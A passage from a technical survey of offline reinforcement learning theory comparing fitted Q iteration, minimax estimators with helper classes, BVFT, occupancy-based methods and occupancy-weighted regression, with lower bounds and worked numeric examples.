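Several other lower bounds look similar but rely on poorer coverage. Chen and Jiang (2019) proved one that holds even for complete classes. Their process is a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own leaf, and one leaf has a slightly higher average reward than the rest. Classes with a small log-size satisfy both realizability and completeness. With two actions and 30 steps, the tree has about a billion leaves, but the log-size of the value class is only 21. The learner has to test the leaves one by one, even if it can choose the data distribution. No distribution can cover a billion leaves well, so C is exponential in the horizon for any choice of data.

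Three other papers also drop completeness and assume only that a linear class contains Q*, but Foster and colleagues explain why none of them settles the conjecture. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) replace concentrability with the weaker condition that the data cover every direction of the feature space, and show that this condition and realizability are not enough for efficient learning. Data can meet the condition and still miss important states and actions, because a few state-action pairs may span the space. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) give a two-state discounted process in which even infinite data that meet the feature condition do not identify the optimal policy. Zanette (2021) gives a somewhat more general lower bound, but no data distribution satisfies concentrability on the processes in that paper, so poor coverage could again explain the failure.

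All three constructions use deterministic transitions. Under concentrability, problems with deterministic transitions can't be hard, because the variance term vanishes and a learner can minimize the Bellman error directly. Random transitions are therefore essential to Foster and colleagues' proof and to Duan and colleagues' lower bound.

### What the proof of the conjecture implies

No offline algorithm can guarantee efficient learning on every problem with a realizable class and a moderate concentrability coefficient, so the need for a condition beyond realizability comes from the offline problem itself rather than from FQI.

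Chen and Jiang pointed out, before anyone had proved the conjecture, that a lower bound of this kind shows only that realizability is not enough, and that completeness is one of several conditions that could be added. A stronger coverage condition, such as requiring the data to include every state that can follow a recorded state-action pair, would also exclude Foster and colleagues' examples. The data in those examples never include Z, although many records lead to it.

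The theorems are also worst-case results. They apply to families of processes whose hidden structure is chosen to make learning hard, so they don't show how often an incomplete class causes trouble with clinical records or robot logs. Some problems are easy even with an incomplete class, as the deterministic two-state example shows.

### When completeness is not enough either

Completeness does not always make up for weaker coverage. FQI's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy, which is rarely realistic. Many practical methods aim to work when the data cover only the optimal policy well. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that realizability and completeness are not sufficient in that case.

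In the basic construction, the learner first chooses between two actions whose average rewards are 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in group B and the other to a random state in group A, but the learner does not know which states are in which group. All states in group A lead to a final state s_A, and all those in group B lead to s_B. At s_B, an action z gives reward 1. At s_A, z gives 0, while one of two other actions gives 1 and the other −2. The data contain both first actions equally often but only z at the end. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, so the data cover it with a ratio of at most 2.

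A small class is complete here because every middle state has the value 1, whichever group it belongs to. For the same reason, the Q* values of the two first actions differ only by Δ. However, a learner that ends up at s_A can't earn its optimal value of 1, because it has no data on the two untried actions. Picking one of them at random gives −1/2 on average, so z is the best choice. Taking the wrong first action therefore lowers the return by 1 + Δ, whereas in most offline problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ lowers it by only Δ.

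To find the better first action, the learner can compare the rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Alternatively, it can look for a middle state that appears in records from both of the first two steps, which takes on the order of √S. An extended version of the construction shows that an expected loss of at most ε̄ requires at least a constant times

(1/ε̄) · min( √S, 1/Δ² )

records. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, the minimum is a million. If the data consisted of complete trajectories, the three-step example would be easy, because each trajectory would show which first action led to s_B. The paper gives a longer construction for that case, in which the minimum also includes 2^H and the bound is smaller by a factor polynomial in H.

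Completeness is still useful for estimating values under partial coverage. The paper shows that a learner can use it to discard bad candidates and keep a set of functions that contains Q* with high probability. Along the optimal policy's path, the squared average Bellman error of every remaining function is at most of order C* H³/n times the log-size, where C* measures how well the data cover the optimal policy. The lower bound arises because several functions with different greedy policies may remain, and the data do not show which policy is safe. In the example, full concentrability would remove this obstacle because the data would include the untried actions at s_A. For linear classes, Golowich and Moitra's algorithm gives a guarantee even with partial coverage.

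## Moving the requirement to a second function class

With one next state per record, a learner that minimizes squared loss over all steps at once minimizes the Bellman error plus the variance of the labels. For a fixed candidate f, this variance is the squared error left by the best possible predictor of the labels from state and action. The learner can estimate it with ordinary regression, by fitting the labels with a second class of functions, and subtract the remaining error from its loss.

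Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) proposed this correction in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*. They used it inside policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Chen and Jiang, and later Duan and colleagues, analysed a version that estimates Q* directly.

### The minimax estimator

The second class is the helper class G, with one set of functions G_h per step. For a candidate f, the label of a record at step h is y = r + max_a′ f_{h+1}(s′, a′). The objective is

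L(f, g) = (1/(nH)) Σ [ (f_h(s, a) − y)² − (g_h(s, a) − y)² ],

where the sum runs over all steps and records. The minimax estimator f̂ is the f in F that minimizes the maximum of L(f, g) over g in G.

Both squares use the same labels, which depend on f but not on g. The maximum over g therefore comes from the least-squares fit of the labels within G. Call this maximum the score of f. On average over the data,

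E[ L(f, g) ] = E(f) − (1/H) Σ_h ‖ g_h − T_h f_{h+1} ‖²_{μ_h}.

If G contains the backups of f, the score with unlimited data is exactly the Bellman error.

The earlier clinic candidate has an exact f_2, but its f_1 gives treating 0.65 instead of 0.75 and waiting 0.70 instead of 0.60. Treated patients have the label 0.9 or 0.4, so the candidate misses every label by 0.25 and its loss is 0.0625. The best helper function predicts 0.75 and has a loss of 0.0525. The difference is 0.01, the square of the candidate's 0.1 error in f_1. For patients whose doctor waited, the losses are 0.07 and 0.06, again a difference of 0.01. At the second visit the candidate and the best helper function are identical, so their losses cancel, including the part due to noise in final health. Averaged over the two visits, the score is 0.005, which equals the Bellman error.

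The correction also fixes the earlier example in which the wrong class had the lower held-out loss. There, Q* had a loss of 0.056 over the two visits, and a function that gave every second-visit patient the value 0.875 had a loss of 0.012. If G contains the backups of both functions, the helper regression subtracts the whole 0.056 from the loss of Q*. The other function's loss stays at 0.012 because it comes from a poor fit to the rewards, so the learner now chooses Q*.

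Substituting d_h = f_h − g_h turns each bracket in the objective into 2d_h(f_h − y) − d_h², where d_h is a proposed correction to f_h. If f_h equals its target, the residuals f_h − y average to zero at every state and action, so no correction makes the expression positive on average. Jiang and Xie describe a closely related method by Dai and colleagues (2018), in which the helper class represents the Bellman errors f_h − T_h f_{h+1} instead of the backups.

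### What the helper class must contain

Duan and colleagues assume that for every step h

sup_{f ∈ F_{h+1}} inf_{g ∈ G_h} ‖ g − T_h f ‖²_{μ_h} ≤ ε_G.

This is the completeness condition with G_h in place of F_h. Because G appears only under the infimum, enlarging it cannot raise ε_G. The usual remedy for a poor fit, choosing a richer class, therefore works for the helper class, though it requires more data. For any given f, a designer can also compare two helper classes fairly by their held-out loss, since both are fit to the same labels.

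A helper class that is too small makes scores too low. Suppose half the first-visit patients received treatment and G_1 contains only functions that give treating and waiting the same value. The best fit to the backup (0.75, 0.60) is then 0.675 for both actions, which misses each value by 0.075. The learner therefore subtracts about 0.0056 (the square of 0.075) too much, and Q* gets a negative score at that visit.

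With unlimited data, a score is never above the Bellman error and never more than ε_G below it. Let f† be the function in F with the smallest Bellman error. The estimator f̂ has the lowest score, so

E(f̂) − ε_G ≤ score(f̂) ≤ score(f†) ≤ E(f†).

Its Bellman error is therefore at most min E(f) + ε_G.

Duan and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough. The squared distance from G to the backups of f, averaged over steps, may be as large as ε_G + ζE(f) for some constant ζ < 1. G then has to be accurate only for candidates that nearly satisfy the Bellman equations. With unlimited data, the argument above gives a Bellman error of at most (min E(f) + ε_G)/(1 − ζ), so ζ = 1/2 doubles the bound. If G contains F, the condition always holds with ζ = 1, because f itself can serve as the approximation to its backups. Requiring ζ < 1 means that G must improve on f by a fixed proportion.

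### Why the enlargement stops after one step

Unlike FQI, the minimax estimator never computes labels from the functions it fits to the backups. It computes them from functions in F and uses each fitted function g only to compute the score. G_h must contain the backups of F_{h+1}, but no class has to contain the backups of G_h.

Suppose a designer adds one function to F_10. If the designer knows the operator, G_9 needs one new function. If the designer knows only that the model is in a set M, G_9 needs up to |M| new functions. The other classes stay the same in both cases, whereas the one-class construction adds up to |M|⁹ functions to F_1.

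The same effect occurs for a standard family, piecewise linear functions, when the process moves from s to 2s mod 1. If F contains functions with up to four linear pieces, a helper class of functions with up to eight pieces is enough at every step, whereas a complete sequence of classes needed 4,096 pieces after ten steps.

A single backup can still be complicated. In Zhou and colleagues' family of processes, F can be a very small network, but the helper network has to be wide enough to represent the zigzag reward. Adding a helper class also doesn't solve the problem in Dong and colleagues' binary-digit process, where Q* is too complicated for a small F.

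### Two classes from a set of models

Given a set M of models, the lists of value functions and backups that Chen and Jiang used in discussing their conjecture can serve as F and G. In the discounted setting, let Q*_m be the optimal value function of model m and T_m its Bellman operator, and define

F = { Q*_m : m in M } and G = { T_m Q*_m′ : m, m′ in M }.

F has at most |M| functions and G at most |M|². If the true model m* is in M, realizability and the helper condition both hold exactly. F then contains the true optimal value function, and G contains the true backup T_m* Q*_m′ of every function Q*_m′ in F.

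G still contains mixtures of models, but each combines at most two because G is only one backup away from F. For a thousand models, the log-sizes of F and G are at most 6.9 and 13.8, for a total of at most 20.7 regardless of the horizon. The one-class construction with γ = 0.9 gave a log-size of up to 309 and was only approximately complete.

Chen and Jiang prove that if F contains Q* and G contains all backups of F, their sample bound for FQI also holds for the minimax estimator, with |F||G| in place of |F|. For the classes built from M, ln(|F||G|) is at most 3 ln |M|. The number of records needed for a policy loss of at most ε̄V, where V is the largest possible value, is therefore of order

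C ln(|M|/δ) / ( ε̄² (1 − γ)⁴ ).

Model-based offline learning, which starts from a set of candidate models, therefore needs good coverage and a correct model in the set, but no separate completeness assumption. The horizon still matters through the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁴. The result addresses how much data is needed but not how much computation. A learner that followed the construction literally would have to solve every model and compute up to a million backups for a set of a thousand models.

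Jiang and Xie describe a more direct method that needs no helper class. The learner picks the model P̂ under which the recorded transitions are most likely. If the true model P is in the set M, the squared total difference between the two models' next-state probabilities, averaged over the data, is of order ln(|M|/δ)/n. With known rewards, the value function of P̂ satisfies the Bellman equation of P̂ exactly. Its Bellman error under P at any state and action is therefore at most γV times the total difference in probability, so its mean squared Bellman error is of order V² ln(|M|/δ)/n. They give the argument for a fixed policy, but it also holds with the maximum over actions.

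Likelihood depends on the entire next state, including parts that have no effect on rewards. The two-class method uses only the models' values and backups, so F and G could still be correct even if every model in the clinic's set were wrong about fifty laboratory results that are irrelevant to health.

The corollary is consistent with Foster and colleagues' proof that realizability and concentrability are not enough. With a helper class G, F can keep its two functions in their construction, but G must contain a backup for every possible set of planted states, and the amount of data required grows with the size of G.

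### Comparison with the FQI bounds

For general classes, Duan and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 states that with probability at least 1 − δ

E(f̂) ≤ min E(f) + ε_G + cH² √( ln(1/δ)/n ) + c Σ_h [ R_n(F_h) + R_n(G_h) + R_n(V_{F_{h+1}}) ],

where c is a constant and V_{F_{h+1}} is again the set of best-value functions. Their Theorem 5.5 gives the fast rate. Write E* for the smallest Bellman error in F. Then

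E(f̂) ≤ E* + ε_G + c√( (E* + ε_G) S ) + cS, where

S = H³ Σ_h [ C̃ (r_F + r_G + r_V) + √( C̃ r_G ε_G ) ] + H² ln(H/δ)/n.

The three r terms are the critical radii of F_h, G_h and V_{F_{h+1}} at step h, and C̃ is a new coverage coefficient. These bounds differ from those for FQI as follows.

| Part of the bound | FQI | Minimax estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Error left with unlimited data | Completeness error ε of F | Smallest Bellman error in F, plus ε_G |
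| Classes whose complexity counts | F | F, G and the best-value functions of F |
| Factor on the critical radii | H | H³C̃ |
| Coverage needed for the fast rate in Bellman error | None | Finite C̃ |

The main gain is in the first row, where the smallest Bellman error in F, E*, now appears explicitly. E* can be far below ε, and a designer can reduce ε_G without changing F. But if the same class serves as both F and G, E* and ε_G can each be as large as ε, so the minimax bound may be up to twice the FQI bound even with unlimited data.

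The bound includes the complexity of the best-value functions because the labels change with the candidate, so the sample has to be representative for all possible labels at once. FQI avoids this term because it fixes f_{h+1} before each regression. Duan and colleagues bound the complexity of the best-value functions by √2 times the number of actions times the complexity of F, measured with actions drawn uniformly at random. For two actions, the factor is about 2.8.

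The ordinary concentrability coefficient C compares the data with policies that begin in the initial state. The coefficient C̃ also covers policies that begin at any logged state-action pair, or at a logged next state with a random action. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's first-visit records come from another hospital, where some patients then enter intensive care. If the clinic's own patients never enter intensive care, and the second-visit records contain no intensive-care cases, C can be finite while C̃ is infinite.

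The fast rate needs this coverage assumption because its complexities measure only functions close to f†. In FQI, a small excess loss in one regression directly implies that the fitted function is close to the best fit. A low minimax score instead limits the Bellman errors of the whole sequence, so to show that f_h is close to f†_h on the data, the proof has to track their differences through later steps, starting from the logged pairs. Duan and colleagues conjecture that any fast bound in terms of these three complexities requires an assumption of this kind.

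With H = 10 and C̃ = 4, the bound multiplies the critical radii by 4,000, compared with 10 for FQI. An alternative theorem by Duan and colleagues avoids C̃ by using the complexity of the loss differences directly. It is useful when that complexity is easy to calculate, as for finite classes, where the theorem recovers Chen and Jiang's result. Chen and Jiang believed their result was the first fast rate for the minimax estimator. Antos and colleagues had earlier obtained a policy loss that shrinks like n^(−1/4).

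### FQI as the case G = F

If G_h = F_h at every step, a score can't be negative, because f_h is available as a helper function. FQI's output has a score of zero, since each f_h is the least-squares fit to the labels from f_{h+1}. Conversely, any sequence with score zero is a possible output of FQI. So in the finite-horizon setting, FQI solves the minimax problem with G = F, and the two methods differ only when G differs from F.

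This explains FQI's failure in the two-state example with small rewards. FQI's answer there scores perfectly when the helper class equals F. If G_h instead contains every pair of values for the two states, ε_G is zero. With unlimited data, the minimax estimator then does at least as well as the zero function, whose Bellman error is 0.00025.

In the discounted setting, the same function f has to provide both the prediction and the labels. Chen and Jiang's Proposition 1 describes the relation when G = F:

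- If the lowest score is zero, the minimax solution is a fixed point of FQI, meaning that another round of regression leaves it unchanged.
- If FQI reaches a fixed point, that function solves the minimax problem.
- If the lowest score is positive, FQI has no fixed point and never settles. The minimax problem still has a solution.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original example, with zero rewards, shows both the added stability and its limits. For γ = 0.9, the score of the function (θ, 2θ) with G = F is 0.016θ². With unlimited data, the minimax estimator therefore returns the true value function, which is zero, while FQI diverges from any nonzero starting point. But the true Bellman error is 0.34θ², about 21 times the score, because F can't represent the backup. For γ = 5/6, the score is zero for every θ, so the estimator can't distinguish the true function from any other in F. With a helper class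 that has a separate value for each state, the score equals the true Bellman error, about 0.28θ².

### The costs

Realizability must be assumed separately, because even a rich helper class G does not ensure that F can represent the true values. Suppose F_2 contains only the true second-visit values, while every function in F_1 gives treating and waiting the same value. If half the patients are treated, the smallest Bellman error is 0.0028. Changing G cannot reduce this error, and the greedy policy has no basis for choosing treatment over waiting.

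Enlarging F while leaving the helper class G unchanged can also raise ε_G, because each function added to F_{h+1} creates a new target for G_h. In the discounted bounds, the same squared error contributes twice as much for the minimax estimator as for FQI. The term that remains in Chen and Jiang's bound on the policy loss even with unlimited data is 2√(Cε)/(1 − γ)² for FQI and, if F contains Q*, 4√(Cε_G)/(1 − γ)² for the minimax estimator. With γ = 0.9, C = 4 and both errors equal to 10^−4, these terms are 4 and 8.

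Computation is the main practical obstacle. FQI solves H regressions in total, while the minimax estimator needs up to H regressions to score a single candidate, and every change to the candidate changes the labels. Jiang and Xie point out that the problem has a closed-form solution when evaluating a fixed policy with linear functions. That solution does not apply when searching for Q*, because the maximum over actions makes the labels nonlinear in the weights.

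Jiang and Xie consider it unclear whether the problem is tractable for neural networks. They cite some successful experiments but warn that minimax training can be hard to tune and behaves very differently from FQI-style methods, which practitioners have refined for years.

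## Guarantees that replace completeness with other conditions

The minimax estimator still needs some class to contain the Bellman backups, though that class no longer has to be F. Other methods drop this requirement, but because realizability and concentrability aren't enough alone, each adds another assumption, such as better coverage, complete trajectories or a class of density ratios.

Some of these methods find a good policy, while others only evaluate a policy chosen in advance. Evaluating every policy and picking the best is rarely practical. As *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* points out, a process with S states and two actions has 2^S deterministic policies. The amount of data needed to evaluate them all accurately at the same time grows with S. This section starts with the methods that find a policy.

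### Comparing candidate functions in pairs

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) starts from a special case in which realizability is enough. Suppose F contains every function that is constant on each cell of some division of the state-action pairs. Least squares then averages the backup over each cell. As in Chen and Jiang's result for cells of states, this is exact value iteration in a modified process that pools the pairs in each cell. Each round of fitting therefore shrinks the largest difference between two functions by the factor γ, so repeated fitting has a single fixed point. If Q* is constant on each cell, it is that fixed point, because backing up Q* returns Q*, and averaging leaves it unchanged.

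Most classes don't have this form. A designer could round the values of all functions in F to a grid and put two state-action pairs in the same cell only if every rounded function gives them the same value. But with 100 grid values and a million functions, there could be up to 100^1,000,000 cells. To limit the number of cells, Xie and Jiang's BVFT compares two candidates at a time. Two functions produce at most 100² = 10,000 cells, however many states there are.

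1. Round the values of every candidate to the grid.
2. For candidates f and f′, form the cells on which both rounded functions are constant.
3. Average the labels r + γ max_a′ f(s′, a′) within each cell. The score of f against f′ is the root-mean-square distance between f and these averages.
4. Find each candidate's worst score against any opponent, and return the greedy policy of the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

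If F contains Q*, every comparison that involves Q* uses cells on which Q* is nearly constant, so Q* gets a low score in all of them. Every other candidate is also compared with Q*, and a low score in that comparison implies that the candidate is close to Q*. A comparison between two wrong functions may be meaningless, but it can't lower a bad candidate's highest score or affect the score of Q*.

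In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state process with γ = 5/6, the minimax estimator with G = F gave every function (θ, 2θ) a score of zero, but BVFT can distinguish between these functions. When it compares (1, 2) with the zero function, it puts the two states in different cells, so the cell averages reproduce the backup of (1, 2), which is (5/3, 5/3). The function (1, 2) then scores 0.53, and the zero function scores 0.

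The guarantee needs stronger coverage than concentrability. For all states and actions, the data distribution μ must satisfy

μ(a | s) ≥ 1/C_A and P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_S μ(s′),

and the initial state distribution must also be at most C_S times μ. Write C = C_A C_S, and let V be the largest possible value. If F contains Q*, Xie and Jiang prove that a policy loss of at most ε̄V takes on the order of

C² ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε̄⁴ (1 − γ)⁸ )

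records. Apart from the log-size, this is the square of FQI's requirement for a complete class. With γ = 0.9, C = 4 and ε̄ = 0.1, and leaving out constants and log-sizes, the two figures are 1.6 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^6. Part of the increase comes from the cells, whose number grows like 1/ε̄². If Q* is not in F, the loss bound grows by at most (4 + 8√C)/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between Q* and its closest member of F.

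The proof requires stronger coverage because errors spread along the modified process, which may reach states that no real policy visits. Unlike ordinary concentrability, a bound on P(s′ | s, a) still holds after averaging over a cell. The condition also rules out Foster and colleagues' hard examples, whose data contain no records from the final state Z.

This condition restricts the process as well as the data. If each of N states follows some state-action pair with certainty, each must make up at least 1/C_S of the data. These shares sum to at most 1, so C_S is at least N. For a deterministic process with a million such states, C_S is too large for the guarantee to be useful. C_S can be much smaller for low-rank processes. In the version of the clinic example where the fifty laboratory results depend only on whether the patient improved, C_S for the second visit is at most 2 if half of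 that visit's records come from improved patients.

BVFT is also too slow for training with a large class, since a million candidates require about 10^12 comparisons.

### Learning where a good policy goes

Zhan and colleagues avoid backups by modelling how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The occupancy d(s, a) of a policy is the discounted share of its time that it spends at (s, a). Occupancies satisfy a flow equation,

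d(s) = (1 − γ) d_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where d_0 is the initial distribution and d(s) is the sum of d(s, a) over actions. Any non-negative solution is the occupancy of some policy, so the best policy solves a linear program that maximizes average reward subject to this equation.

The learner represents the occupancy by its density ratio w = d/μ, chosen from a class W. It enforces the flow equation with multipliers v, chosen from a class of state-value functions. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, PRO-RL, solves

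max_w min_v (1 − γ) E[ v(s_0) ] + E[ w(s, a) ( r + γ v(s′) − v(s) ) ] − α E[ φ(w(s, a)) ],

where the last two expectations are over the data and φ is a strongly convex penalty such as w²/2. Since v(s′) is never squared, label variance causes no bias and one next state per record is enough. The final policy picks each action with probability proportional to w(s, a) times the probability that the data-collecting policy would pick it. If nobody knows that policy, the learner can estimate it by imitation.

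The two classes must contain the optimal ratio and multiplier for the penalized problem, and the data need to cover only the corresponding policy. Enlarging either class can't break these conditions, so it works again as a remedy for a poor fit. In Foster and colleagues' construction, the ratio is zero at unplanted states, so W would need a different function for every possible planted subset, which makes W very large.

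Without the penalty, the method can fail even with infinite data. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, two initial actions lead to states B and C, respectively, and both states have an optimal value of 1. At C, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the data contain no records from C. The unpenalized objective is the same for the ratio that leads to B and the ratio that leads to C, so the learner may choose C, where it has no data to show which action is better. The penalty makes the optimal ratio unique, and any ratio with a nearly optimal objective value must be close to it.

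The penalty also determines the rate. A sampling error of order n^(−1/2) in the objective can cause an error of order n^(−1/4)/√α in the ratio. With α fixed, getting within ε̄ of the penalized optimum takes on the order of 1/ε̄⁴ records. Getting within ε̄ of the true optimum requires shrinking α in proportion to ε̄, which raises the requirement to order 1/ε̄⁶, so halving ε̄ takes 64 times as many records.

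Approximation errors have a larger effect for the same reason. If the classes approximate their targets with error ε_app, the remaining loss is of order ε_app^(1/2) relative to the penalized optimum and ε_app^(1/3) relative to the true optimum. For ε_app = 0.001, these are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

The assumption is harder to interpret because the functions that the classes must contain change with α. Zhan and colleagues show that when α is below some threshold, the optimal ratio stops changing and the multiplier is within order α of the true optimal values, but the threshold depends on the process. A variant of PRO-RL caps w at a chosen limit, and its guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that the data cover to that extent. Computation is manageable for linear and other convex classes, but neural networks again lead to a difficult max-min problem.

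### Whole trajectories instead of single transitions

Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) gave a positive answer to Foster and colleagues' open question about complete trajectories for linear classes that contain the value function of every policy. They proved that, in this setting and under concentrability, complete trajectories are enough to find a good policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* improves their bound and extends the result to policy evaluation.

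The paper gives a small example. In one state, the action "up" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The action "down" gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0.5. Both actions have value 1 under every policy, so a single feature equal to 1 for both can represent every value function. The class is still incomplete, because the backup of the zero function is (1, 0.5) and the class must give both actions the same value. If both actions appear equally often in the data, the best fit is 0.75 and the completeness error is 0.0625.

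The choice of action doesn't matter here, so the learner can treat "down" as having exactly the same effect as "up". The same class is complete for this modified process.

The range of a state is the largest difference, under any policy, between the values of two actions there. The modification removes the choice of action in every state whose range is below a threshold α. This changes a policy's value by at most Hα, and the modified process is linear in the features, so the backup of any bounded function is linear too. A smaller α reduces the change in value but requires longer weight vectors, with lengths of order 1/α.

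The learner does this when it computes the labels. Starting from the next state, it follows the trajectory and adds the logged reward at each state it should skip. At the first state it should not skip, it adds the best predicted value and stops. A separate transition can't provide such a label because it ends after one step.

The ranges are unknown, so the states to skip are unknown too. A suitable skipping rule can be described with on the order of Hd² parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm for finding a policy runs FQI with many rules and selects from a set of fits that are all close to the values of actual policies. None of these fits can exceed the optimal value by much, and the fit from the correct rule is at most about Hα below it, so the algorithm can safely choose the fit with the highest predicted value at the start. Choosing the highest prediction doesn't work for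 evaluating a fixed policy, because skipping can raise or lower that policy's value.

The numbers of trajectories needed for an error of ε̄ are, up to logarithmic factors,

C³ H⁷ d³ / ε̄² for finding a policy and C⁵ H⁷ d³ / ε̄² for evaluating one.

Evaluation also requires knowledge of the policy that collected the data. The dependence on ε̄ is as good as in ordinary regression, but the other factors are large. With H = 10, d = 10, C = 4 and ε̄ = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible return), the expressions are 6.4 × 10^11 and about 10^13. The algorithm for finding a policy also has no known efficient implementation, because the set of fits is not convex.

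Both linearity and the inclusion of every policy's value function are important to the assumption. If the class contains only the value function of the policy in question, trajectories are not enough. Jia and colleagues (2024) proved this for evaluation, and Liu and colleagues (2026) proved it for finding the optimal policy. The paper also lists as impossible the case of general, nonlinear classes that contain every policy's value function, citing Foster and colleagues.

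### How incompleteness acts near the solution

When the policy π is fixed, the backup replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the policy's choices, and the target is the policy's value function Q^π. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* analyses the minimax estimator with G = F in this setting. It assumes that F contains Q^π and measures incompleteness relative to the Bellman error, by the factor

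β = sup_{f ∈ F} inf_{g ∈ F} ‖ g − Tf ‖_μ / ‖ f − Tf ‖_μ.

The denominator is the root-mean-square Bellman error of f, and the numerator is the part of the backup that F can't represent. Since g = f is always allowed, β lies between 0 and 1. A complete class has β = 0.

With unlimited data, the score of f is ‖f − Tf‖² minus the smallest value of ‖g − Tf‖², so it is at least (1 − β²)‖f − Tf‖². If β is below 1, a low score therefore guarantees a low Bellman error. This is Duan and colleagues' relaxed condition on the helper class with ζ = β² and no fixed error. The resulting bound on the error in the policy's predicted value is, up to constants,

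(1/(1 − γ)) · (1/(1 − β)) · √( C ln(|F|/δ)/n ).

Incompleteness slows learning here, but more data can still remove the error it causes. With β = 0.7, the bound is about three times as large as for a complete class, so the same accuracy takes roughly ten times as many records.

The two-state process has only one policy, so the factor is easy to calculate. With equal weight on both states, β² = 0.8γ²/(5 − 12γ + 8γ²).

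| Discount factor γ | β | 1/(1 − β) | Growth per round of fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 5/6 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 42 | 1.08 |

The completeness error is infinite in every row, yet the problem is easy at γ = 0.5. At γ = 5/6, every function in the class is a fixed point, so the factor is infinite. At γ = 0.9, the class again has only one fixed point, but fitted Q iteration moves away from it. The bound applies to the minimax solution and to the limit of fitted Q iteration if it converges, so it gives no guarantee for the iterates when they diverge.

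Enlarging F can raise β, just as it can raise the completeness error. In the three-state process with evenly spread data and γ = 0.9, β is 0 for one cell, 0.82 for two cells and 0 for three. Computing β requires the Bellman operator, which the learner doesn't have. The paper states its theorems for policy evaluation and argues that the same proof works with the maximum over actions.

### Regression in the policy's own distribution

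In the two-state process, the growth stops if the data match the states the process visits. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* does the same for any fixed policy by keeping the labels of fitted Q evaluation and changing only the weight of each record.

To define the weights, start from a logged state, follow the target policy, and stop after each visit with probability 1 − η. Let d be the distribution of the state-action pair at which the process stops. If ξ is the distribution of the first pair and dP is the distribution one step after d, then

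d = (1 − η) ξ + η dP.

It follows that dP is at most d/η everywhere. For any function g, averaging over next states and actions can't increase its mean square, so

‖ P_π g ‖²_d ≤ ‖ g ‖²_{dP} ≤ ‖ g ‖²_d / η,

where P_π g is the expected value of g at the next step. A backup therefore shrinks the distance between two functions by at least the factor γ/√η, measured in the norm of d. Least squares with the weights w = d/μ is a projection in the same norm, and projection onto a convex class never increases distances. The combined step is therefore stable whenever η exceeds γ². With η = γ = 0.9 the factor is 0.95.

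If the data are spread evenly over the two states, this d puts 5 per cent of its weight on the first state and 95 per cent on the second, so the regression weights are 0.1 and 1.9. With these weights, the estimate shrinks by 9 per cent a round, whereas unweighted regression makes it grow by 8 per cent.

If F doesn't contain Q^π, the distance from the fixed point to Q^π is at most 1/(1 − γ/√η) times the distance from Q^π to its best approximation in F. That multiplier is 19.5 for η = γ = 0.9. Raising η brings it closer to 10 but may make the weights vary more. The bound depends on F only through how well F approximates Q^π, so adding functions to F can't make it worse.

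Occupancy weights also avoid the exponential growth of importance-sampling weights. Jiang and Xie illustrate that growth with a one-state, two-action process in which the data come from actions chosen at random and the target policy always picks the same action. The occupancy weight in this process never exceeds 2, however long the episode.

### The price of estimated weights

The learner has to estimate the weights, but errors in them matter only when the class F can't represent a backup. If it can, any positive weights give the same fit. The theorem's extra error term is therefore the product of the relative weight error and the part of the backup that F misses. More data can improve estimated weights, but for unweighted regression the relative error is a fixed mismatch between the data and the policy.

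Realizability, meaning that F contains Q^π, reduces the error further because the missed part vanishes as the estimate approaches Q^π. For functions of d variables with smoothness s, a relative weight error e_w then contributes an error of order e_w^(1+2s/d). With s = 2 and d = 4, an error of 0.1 in the weights contributes about 0.01 before constants. The sampling error grows with the square root of the largest weight, so poor coverage still increases it. The theory also requires a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed width.

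The paper estimates the weights with fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), which starts with all weights equal to 1. In each round, FORE pairs the logged next states with actions drawn from the target policy and weights these pairs by the current estimate. It mixes them with the starting pairs in the proportions η and 1 − η, then fits the density ratio between this mixture and the data. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) describes an implementation that first estimates two simpler ratios, one between the starting pairs and the logged data and the other between the next-step pairs and the logged data. Any standard density-ratio method works for this, including a classifier trained to tell two samples apart. The two estimates stay fixed during the iteration, and the learner may clip extreme values.

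With these weights, the procedure is consistent if F contains Q^π, the ratio class contains the true ratio, and that ratio is bounded above and away from zero. Neither class has to contain any backups. The argument depends on a fixed policy, but in FQI the greedy policy changes from round to round, and so does the distribution that the weights should match.

In two sets of small problems with exact weights, the weighted method stayed stable as the mismatch between data and policy grew, while the unweighted method converged slowly or diverged. Learned weights gave a modest gain on 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions from a version of CartPole, a pole-balancing task. They reduced the average absolute error in the policy's estimated value from 6.00 to 5.15 and helped on 44 of the datasets. The small problems are good evidence for the mechanism, but the CartPole results show that most of the error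 can remain after reweighting.

### Calibrating a finished value function

A weaker goal is to make an existing value function consistent on average. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a state-value function v Bellman calibrated if

v(s) = E_π[ r + γ v(s′) | v(s) ].

Among all states with the same predicted value, the average label must equal that value. The true value function satisfies this condition, but so do many inaccurate functions.

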